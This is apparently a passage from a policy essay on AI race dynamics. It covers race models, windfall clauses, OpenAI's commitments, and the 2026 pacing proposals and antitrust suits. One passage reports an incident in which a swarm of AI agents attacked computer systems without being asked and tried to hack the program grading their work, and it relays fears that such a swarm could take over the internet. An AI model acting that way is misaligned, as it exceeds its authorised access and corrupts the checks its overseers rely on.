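The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that today's trade matters less than the trade a state expects in the future. A state that depends on others has good reason to stay peaceful if it expects to keep trading, but may act aggressively while it still can if it expects to be cut off. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until an American embargo in the summer of 1941, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

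The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions, such as whether to rely on a rival's chips. Suppose reliance is worth 100 to a state if supplies continue, being cut off later costs it 150, and building its own chips is worth 20. If p is the chance that supplies continue, the state should rely on its rival only if:

100p − 150(1 − p) > 20

It therefore needs to be more than 68% confident. (These are invented numbers, not Copeland's.) The next table shows what happens if AI makes the chips more valuable.

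| Case | Value if supplies continue | Loss if cut off | Value of own chips | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 150 | 20 | 68% |
| Everything grows tenfold | 1,000 | 1,500 | 200 | 68% |
| The loss stays the same | 1,000 | 150 | 200 | 30% |

Larger gains encourage a country to rely on a foreign supplier only if the damage from losing supplies does not grow too. With AI chips, that damage would probably grow, as it would have with atomic power under the Baruch Plan. Stockpiles or a second supplier would encourage reliance more than a promise of greater wealth would.

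Expectations about tariffs have affected trade between the United States and China before. When Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, average American tariffs on Chinese goods barely changed from about 4%, but they were no longer at risk of jumping to about 37% if Congress refused to renew China's trade status. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), found that American factory jobs fell most in the industries where that risk had been greatest. Companies had evidently been waiting for assurance that tariffs would stay low before they moved production.

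Chinese chip buyers have had the opposite experience. They lost access to one Nvidia chip in 2022 and to its replacement in 2023, then saw the United States block the H20, release it and later offer the H200. They would struggle to feel 68% confident about the next one, so Beijing's preference for Chinese chips makes sense. But uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because China began a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, long before these controls.

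Copeland's theory explains American behavior less well. In 2022 Sullivan feared what China would do with the chips, and did not argue that it was about to stop trading. His concern is closer to Powell's explanation, in which a state worries about a partner's gains because the partner could use them against it. The United States did face a sudden loss of supplies in October 2025, when it depended heavily on Chinese rare earths. It threatened tariffs and then bargained. A government with no nuclear weapons to consider, or with little to offer in exchange, might have reacted more violently.

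### Britain and Germany before 1914

The First World War is the usual example of trade failing to prevent war. Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable. Britain was Germany's largest export market, but the two countries raced to build battleships and went to war in 1914.

Copeland thinks German leaders had come to fear that other empires might cut off their access to raw materials and markets. This fits his theory, but German trade was still growing in 1913, so he has to show that officials feared a decline that had not begun. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu, in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), defend the view that trade moderates rivalry. They argue that the powers with the closest economic ties had settled earlier crises peacefully, and that the war began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which were less connected, before alliances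 drew in the rest.

If Gartzke and Lupu are right, close trade between the two strongest countries gives limited protection when a quarrel starts over a third country. Today, such a quarrel is most likely to start over Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200 chip. A war there could destroy the chip supply that both powers' hopes for AI depend on, which gives them a strong reason for caution. That reason would weaken if either power came to believe that it could take the factories intact or no longer needed them.

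## Models and experiments on sharing the prize of an AI race

In most of the AI race models below, splitting the prize more fairly makes the race safer, while a larger prize either makes no difference or makes the race more dangerous. The models differ on how much sharing is enough and on whether the risk of a shared disaster makes rivals more careful.

### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

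A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind if:

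s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps its rival from overtaking. This level is the lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

When μ is 1, even the most capable team would have to give up its entire score to be completely safe. With two teams, the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible leads, is then e − e²/3, where e is enmity, or 67% when e is 1. With five teams it would be 83%, because the top two are usually closer together. A higher μ makes the race safer because cutting corners then matters less than skill.

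The size of the prize does not appear in these formulas. Enmity is the ratio of the loss from a rival's victory to the loss from a disaster, so multiplying the value of every outcome by a thousand would leave it unchanged. Growth reduces enmity only if it makes losing to a rival less bad relative to a disaster.

The next table applies this to a race in which the winner takes 90% of the world's resources, the loser keeps 10%, and a disaster leaves each with 1% of what it has today. It uses the same three assumptions about how states value resources as the earlier examples based on Drexler's argument. (The percentages are illustrations, not results from the paper.)

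| How states value resources | Chance of disaster, no growth | Chance of disaster, thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 63% | 63% |
| Logarithmically | 36% | 17% |
| Up to a limit | 56% | 0.4% |

Abundance alone can therefore make a race much safer, even with a very unequal split, but only for states that will soon have enough. The loser must also be able to count on its 10%, because if the winner could take that away, enmity would stay high however rich the world became.

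### Giving away the prize

A windfall clause is a developer's advance commitment to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI, and it reduces enmity directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to the model. If the winner must give half the prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own success, losing is only half as bad. An enmity of 1 becomes 0.5, and with two teams and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%. Giving away the whole prize would remove the danger.

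Teams may value the causes less than that. If they consider giving away the whole prize 40% as bad as a disaster, giving away half reduces enmity only from 1 to 0.625, and the chance of disaster is still 49%.

A more serious limit for states is that they may worry less about losing wealth than about what the winner could do with its power. If that fear accounts for 0.6 of an enmity of 1, and the loss of wealth for only 0.4, sharing the wealth would remove only the 0.4. The last column is an illustration and does not come from the paper.

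| Share of the wealth given away | Chance of disaster if enmity is all about wealth | Chance of disaster if 0.6 of it is fear of the winner's power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 42% | 59% |
| All | 0% | 48% |

Teams in the model have good reason to sign. At an enmity of 1, each team expects racing to bring it only one-sixth of the value of a victory, because it wins half the races and the winner's AI is safe a third of the time. A clause that gave away the whole prize would make the race safe, so a team should accept it as long as the donations are worth more to it than that. Bova and colleagues find that the incentive to sign generally grows as the race becomes more dangerous. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, to prevent some teams from relying on the restraint of others.

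They also argue that the commitment is credible, because a team that learns its position partway through the race would usually want to keep the clause. For example, a leader with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, which thinks donations are 40% as bad as a disaster, has an expected payoff of 0.3 without a clause. With a clause that gives away 80% of the prize, the leader can choose complete safety, and its expected payoff rises to 0.68.

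But this gives the leader a reason to keep the clause only until it wins. Once its AI works, the leader gets 0.68 by honouring the promise and 1 by breaking it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but in their model the winner always pays. A rival that expected the winner to break its promise would have no reason to race less hard, so the benefit could be lost before anyone had won.

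In the model, a team so far ahead that it could be completely safe and still win would refuse the clause, because it would gain nothing and lose part of its prize. A government that felt sure of its lead would have the same reason to refuse, so the best time to agree on sharing is while the result is still uncertain.

### A disaster that waiting does not prevent

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cuts its safety raises the danger to itself, and this limits how far it will go. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this limit can disappear near the end of a race. Two states are about to deploy powerful AI. Let V be its value, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each state, I the cost of deployment, and S the share of the value that goes to the state that deploys second. The payoffs are:

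Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a disaster would hit both states whichever of them caused it. It therefore cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever:

(1 − 2S)πV > I

Suppose AI has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a disaster would cost each state 1,000, and the loser gets nothing. Each state will rush to deploy once AI is worth more than 12.5, although even the leader should expect a loss unless it is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a disaster would cost 10,000, the upper limit rises to about 2,500 while the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster only widens the range in which states act against their own interests.

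Fear of disaster can even make a state hurry. If it thinks its own AI has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 50, five times the cost of deployment. If each state believed its own AI was safer, both would have this reason to rush.

Sharing the prize works better than fear here, but only if the shares are nearly equal. The table uses the same invented numbers.

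| Loser's share | Value at which each state rushes | Value at which the leader can expect a gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 350 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 437.5 |
| 49% | 625 | 515 |
| 50% | Never | 525 |

The suicide region disappears when the loser's share reaches about 48.8%. If the harm from a disaster were only 100, a share of 40% would be enough. The required share rises with the danger, so a modest pledge would help least in the most dangerous races.

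A larger prize strengthens the incentive to lead whenever the loser's share is below half. If the loser gets 25% and the value of AI rises from 1,000 to a million, the advantage of leading rises from 390 to almost 400,000. Tan's model assumes that states value wealth in proportion to the amount. The advantage would be far smaller if extra wealth mattered less to states as they grew richer, but it might still be enough to make them deploy first. In Drexler's matrix, restraint is attractive because a small chance of disaster outweighs the slight extra benefit of winning everything. But if the chance of disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, it gives the state no reason to hold back, and even a slight benefit is a reason to deploy first, provided it exceeds the cost of deployment.

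Tan's other remedy is liability. A developer would deposit money before deploying AI and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To close the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to each side, which nobody could pay if the disaster were global. Smaller deposits would still help, but deposits seem better suited to companies than to great powers, because no authority could collect from a great power that won the race.

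### Whether the rival might hold back

Three RAND researchers reach a more hopeful result about danger. In the model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the risks of doing so. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of winning anyway. If its rival holds back, a country does best by holding back too, as long as:

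(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. The left side is then 20, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 20 and has two stable outcomes, like the stag hunt, if c is above it. Dividing the same total into 80 and 40 lowers the threshold to 10, and making the original prizes ten times larger raises it to 200. So the division of the prize matters here, as in Tan, and a larger prize is again harmful unless the cost of racing grows with it.

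The two models lead to different conclusions about danger because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when a state holds back. In the RAND model, two countries that both hold back avoid the harm, so restraint is stable if the harm would be great enough. In Tan's model, a state that waits merely lets its rival deploy AI that is just as likely to fail. Tan says the models differ because the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

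In both the RAND model and Tan's equations, accelerating is the better choice if the rival is racing. Once one country races in the RAND model, both bear the cost whatever the other does, so the cost cancels out of the other's decision, as it does in Tan's equations. This is why Abraham and colleagues find that mutual acceleration remains stable however high the cost. Danger encourages restraint only when a state has some reason to think its rival will hold back too, so without a way to check, even two governments terrified of AI could race.

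Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which powerful AI may arrive in any round and countries benefit from ordinary progress until then. Restraint is easier to sustain when arrival seems distant and steady development brings more benefit than acceleration, because a country that cheats then has more to lose in later rounds.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are better reasons for holding back. Supporters of an American race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Even if the project succeeded, whoever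 controlled the system would have enough power at home to end American democracy.

They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma" with the same structure as the stag hunt. Their argument doesn't rely on shared wealth, because the dangers of racing are enough to make restraint attractive. But a government has to accept all the dangers to find it persuasive. A government that accepts the military assumption can still want to race if it expects to keep control of its AI and doubts that its rival would dare to attack.

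Katzke and Futerman think governments could verify restraint, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Both claims are doubtful when commercial companies build the most advanced systems and sell access to them. The dispute over chip exports involves the same difficulty.

Most of these models treat the rivals as equals. Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe while pausing carries none. When the two are almost level, racing is often the only stable outcome, because a small burst of speed can decide the winner. When one is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause, while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Guaranteeing the laggard a share of the prize would be an obvious way to get it to accept a pause. Uncertainty about what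 it takes to build superintelligence makes pausing sensible under more conditions, which supports Drexler's view that governments should be wary of betting on a victory they cannot predict.

States can also slow a rival down instead of speeding up their own work. In a model from RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the two sides sabotage each other anyway. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and of pre-emptive strikes makes this worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model adds catastrophic risks that accumulate, so growth alone is not enough.

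### Slowing down without an agreement

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that develop AI, watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances more slowly than the firms can. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research.

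Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If the annual risk of disaster from being ahead of safety research is below about 5%, the firms race. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 10%, pacing is stable and unlimited racing is not.

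In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the risk, so danger does not cancel out as it does in Tan's model. The rival adds no danger until it catches up, and by then it may have reason to slow down too. But if AI is already far enough ahead of safety research, the leader in the model keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave the leader exposed to disaster in the meantime.

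Firms find it harder to slow down when progress is more profitable. If a year at full speed added twice as much to a firm's own profits and took twice as much from its rival's, both thresholds would double, to 10% and 20%. Slowing down also delays the wealth that AI would bring, so the prospect of that wealth gives firms a reason to hurry. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit. They would slow down sooner if they also considered what a disaster would do to everyone else, which governments have more reason to do than companies.

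Secrecy weakens restraint further. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm can speed up for some time before its rival finds out. If safety research halves the pace of progress, six months of secret racing would give the firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress.

The delay matters less when the danger is greater. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 15% a year, they can sustain pacing with a delay of at most about five months when the annual risk is 5.2%, about two years at 6%, and about eight years at 8%. Above 10%, they can sustain it with any delay. If AI advanced ten times faster, and everything else in the example sped up with it, these maximum delays would be a tenth as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the actual delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, examine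 their internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues had reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. The table applies their formulas to two teams with a μ of 1.

| What teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

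In this model, the race is safest when the teams have no information. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others afterwards, so learning that a rival is close only pressures the leader to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating.

Tan's analysis suggests that both effects could occur in the same race. While both states are far from deploying powerful AI, reliable monitoring would reassure them and give them time for safety work. Near the end, the laggard might learn from monitoring that it was about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing, so that the laggard has less to fear if it learns that it is losing.

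### How people play the race

Experiments can test whether people respond to these incentives as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

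In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the player leading at the end won 100 points, and players split the prize only if they tied. Unsafe choices also earned more points in every round. But the winner risked losing everything, with a probability that rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Players in all three groups faced the temptation to race ahead, but two unsafe players could expect to do worse than two safe ones only in the two groups with higher maximum risks.

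Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting their data, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% still chose unsafe development often, and not significantly less often than those facing 60%. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns using regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. Players whose first choice was unsafe were also more likely to choose unsafe development later.

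The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, players who were further behind chose unsafe development more often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players whose own last choice had been unsafe, the estimated effect disappeared or slightly reversed. The experiment did not assign anyone to fall behind, so the players who did may have differed in other ways. These findings came from exploring the data after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

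If these results hold up, they fit the models in which a state's choice depends mainly on what it expects its rival to do. They can't settle the disagreement between Tan and the RAND researchers about shared disasters, because only a winner could lose its points in this game, and the player who finished behind was safe from the winner's recklessness.

Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same game, and added versions with three to five players. The models followed no common strategy. Some with similar overall rates of unsafe choices responded quite differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind. Models that could recall the rules correctly often lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs, and rewording the game could change their choices. Pham and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. The results give little reason to use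 language models in place of people in experiments like this one, let alone in place of governments.

Neither experiment varied how much of the prize the loser received. The closest evidence comes from older experiments on contests and tournaments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review. Participants often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner, although the effect depended on the rules and on how they had done before. This supports the prediction that a more equal split would make a race safer, but the contests involved ordinary rewards, and the loser had nothing to fear from the winner's power. A closer test would add a disaster that harms both players, vary the loser's share, and let some winners decide afterwards whether to pay it.

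## Pledges by AI developers to share gains or slow down

OpenAI abandoned its most generous promise to share gains before it could take effect, and no developer appears to have signed the most carefully designed one. When developers discussed slowing down in late 2026, their main reason was danger. If promises to share gains can restrain racing anywhere, they should work among AI developers, because companies should be easier to bind than states. A court can enforce a company's contracts, and a regulator can fine it.

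### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

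Such a promise could make a race much safer, since a leader with no rival close behind has time to be careful. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough to building AGI, is careful enough and has the right values, and a company that has fallen behind has good reason to find fault with the leader. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, as currently winning the AI race, yet OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. A rival could not sue to enforce it, because the charter is a public statement and not a contract.

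### The profit cap

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft about 27%. The table compares the two arrangements, using a hypothetical total of $1 trillion for the caps.

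| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the stake than under the profit cap if OpenAI is very successful, but far worse if AI brings the kind of abundance Drexler imagines. It will also get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which narrows the difference. The cap would have cost investors little in ordinary times but almost everything after a vast expansion. By 2025 they were no longer willing to accept that, and SoftBank could have cut a promised investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This is a mild form of the commitment problem, because OpenAI gave up the promise before it had won anything.

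The law still protected part of OpenAI's promise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, examined the restructuring, and after talks with them OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control. Promises by great powers lack this protection because no official has that kind of authority over those governments.

### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more general promise, in the form of a legal contract, in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Bova and colleagues explain that its original purpose was fairness, and the possible effect on racing was a bonus. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated the clause with rates that rise with profits, like income tax bands. The dollar figures below assume world output of $117 trillion, roughly its level in 2025.

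| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of that band given away |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Below $117 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.7 trillion | 50% |

Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about $132 billion in 2025, so it would have owed only about $150 million. The clause also depends on one company winning most of the market. A single developer earning 9% of world output would give away about 1.6% of world output. Ten developers splitting the same profits equally would together give away only 0.08%.

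The proposal left the choice of recipients largely open, but a clause that paid only American charities would do little to reassure the Chinese government. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American company law allows directors to sign such a clause, because companies may give to charity and the goodwill could help the business. A court could then order a company to pay, although the company might first reduce its reported profit by paying staff more or reinvesting.

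Bova and colleagues note that signing the clause seemed to give away little expected revenue because a windfall was unlikely. The expected cost looks higher now. Karpf points out that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. If it earned $3 trillion a year, it would owe about $377 billion of that under the clause. Investors paying for the chance of a windfall have a reason to object to giving part of it away.

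Other promises are weaker or depend on governments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but this leaves other shareholders' profits untouched. In June 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic was willing to pay its "fair share" if AI companies made transformative profits. Policies under discussion included new taxes, a sovereign wealth fund and a universal basic income. A tax does not depend on the winner's goodwill, but it mainly helps the citizens of the country that collects it. Amodei also wrote in his essay that democracies should share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them.

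### What makes developers cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, treats safety as a problem much like the prisoner's dilemma. It lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that others will cooperate, and the other four each change a payoff.

In the stag hunt used earlier, a player needed to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back. The table changes one payoff at a time by a single point. (The numbers are illustrations, not theirs.)

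| Condition | Payoff that changes | Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both hold back | 6 to 7 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone | 5 to 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone | 0 to 1 | 0% |
| Shared downside | Both race | 1 to 0 | 0% |

Shared gains help, but a point of protection against betrayal helps more here because it removes the entire penalty for trusting a rival that races.

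Today's AI developers would all profit if the public trusted the industry, but no arrangement divides those profits, so each developer still wants the largest share. The advantage of racing alone is probably growing as AI does more of the work of building better AI, since a small lead could then widen quickly. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers while still paying for the computing power it has ordered. But it is less exposed than a state would be, because no rival can invade it and its shareholders can buy shares in a competitor.

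Trust between AI developers is low. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, has sued it. Of the conditions for cooperation, the shared downside has changed most, because a serious accident at one company could harm all of them or lead to strict rules for all developers, including careful ones.

### Rivals that own parts of each other

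Some developers already share gains through ownership. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings in 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft already owned part of OpenAI.

Because of its 14% stake in Anthropic, Google gains only $86 overall if $100 of profit moves from Anthropic to Google. This slightly weakens Google's motive to beat Anthropic, but it doesn't change Anthropic's motive to beat Google, because Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google. Google's stake also came without voting rights, so Google could not use it to slow Anthropic down.

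Evidence from other industries is mixed. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines. Later researchers disputed the result. If the estimate is right, shared profits do soften competition, but at customers' expense.

Companies that supply several AI developers have different incentives. Nvidia owns shares in AI developers, but it also sells more chips when they race. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and Google, also benefits from a race. Both suppliers would lose from a catastrophe, but neither has much commercial reason to want developers to slow down.

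Developers find it easier to cooperate against an outsider. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* mentions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. Snidal's argument about relative gains predicts this kind of cooperation.

### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

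He wanted developers to take enough time to make each generation of models safe, rather than halt, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps.

| Step | Who would act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's | Each company; Anthropic committed to this immediately |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support |
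| Coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified | The United States and other democracies |

Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing.

Amodei bases his case on shared danger. He expects AI to cure most major diseases and create "a world of abundance", but he uses these benefits mainly as a reason to keep building. None of the three steps in his plan would divide the wealth. He also says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead. This is closer to a promise about relative gains than to Drexler's hope that larger gains would make relative position unimportant.

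In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei supported cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official who accepts that AI is dangerous could still see little reason to join a plan meant to keep China behind.

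### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics suspected that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial racing was dangerous, but objected to letting the leading company set the pace. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because the government can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors.

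Officials were sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called the exemption request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

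Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead, but that does not make its fears insincere. Competitors with less to gain from keeping the current ranking also supported the idea. The effect on competition would depend on the rules. A limit on how fast the most advanced models are developed would hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. Compulsory audits would do more to protect large companies, which can easily afford them. A private agreement among the leaders would be the easiest to abuse, because they could set its terms to suit themselves.

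### When competition law forbids the agreement

American law is very suspicious of agreements between competitors to restrict output. Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some agreements without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that courts could condemn a joint pause in this way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The risk depends on the form of the pause.

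| Form of pause | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Competitors may simply go ahead |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test restrains the others | Fairly strong |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High | Strongest |

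The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. Safety may not be a defence. Felstead cites a case in which engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a global catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would not want to rely on that.

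On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a legal waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as an offer, an acceptance and proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

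No competition law prevents the United States and China from agreeing to slow down, but no court could make either of them comply. For companies, a law requiring a pause would solve both problems, because courts could enforce it and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but an unlikely one in the near term. Clearer guidance from regulators would be easier to obtain, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether safety cooperation even needs it. An American law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue, so developers that want a legal limit at home also have reason to want an agreement between governments.

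### What developers have done since

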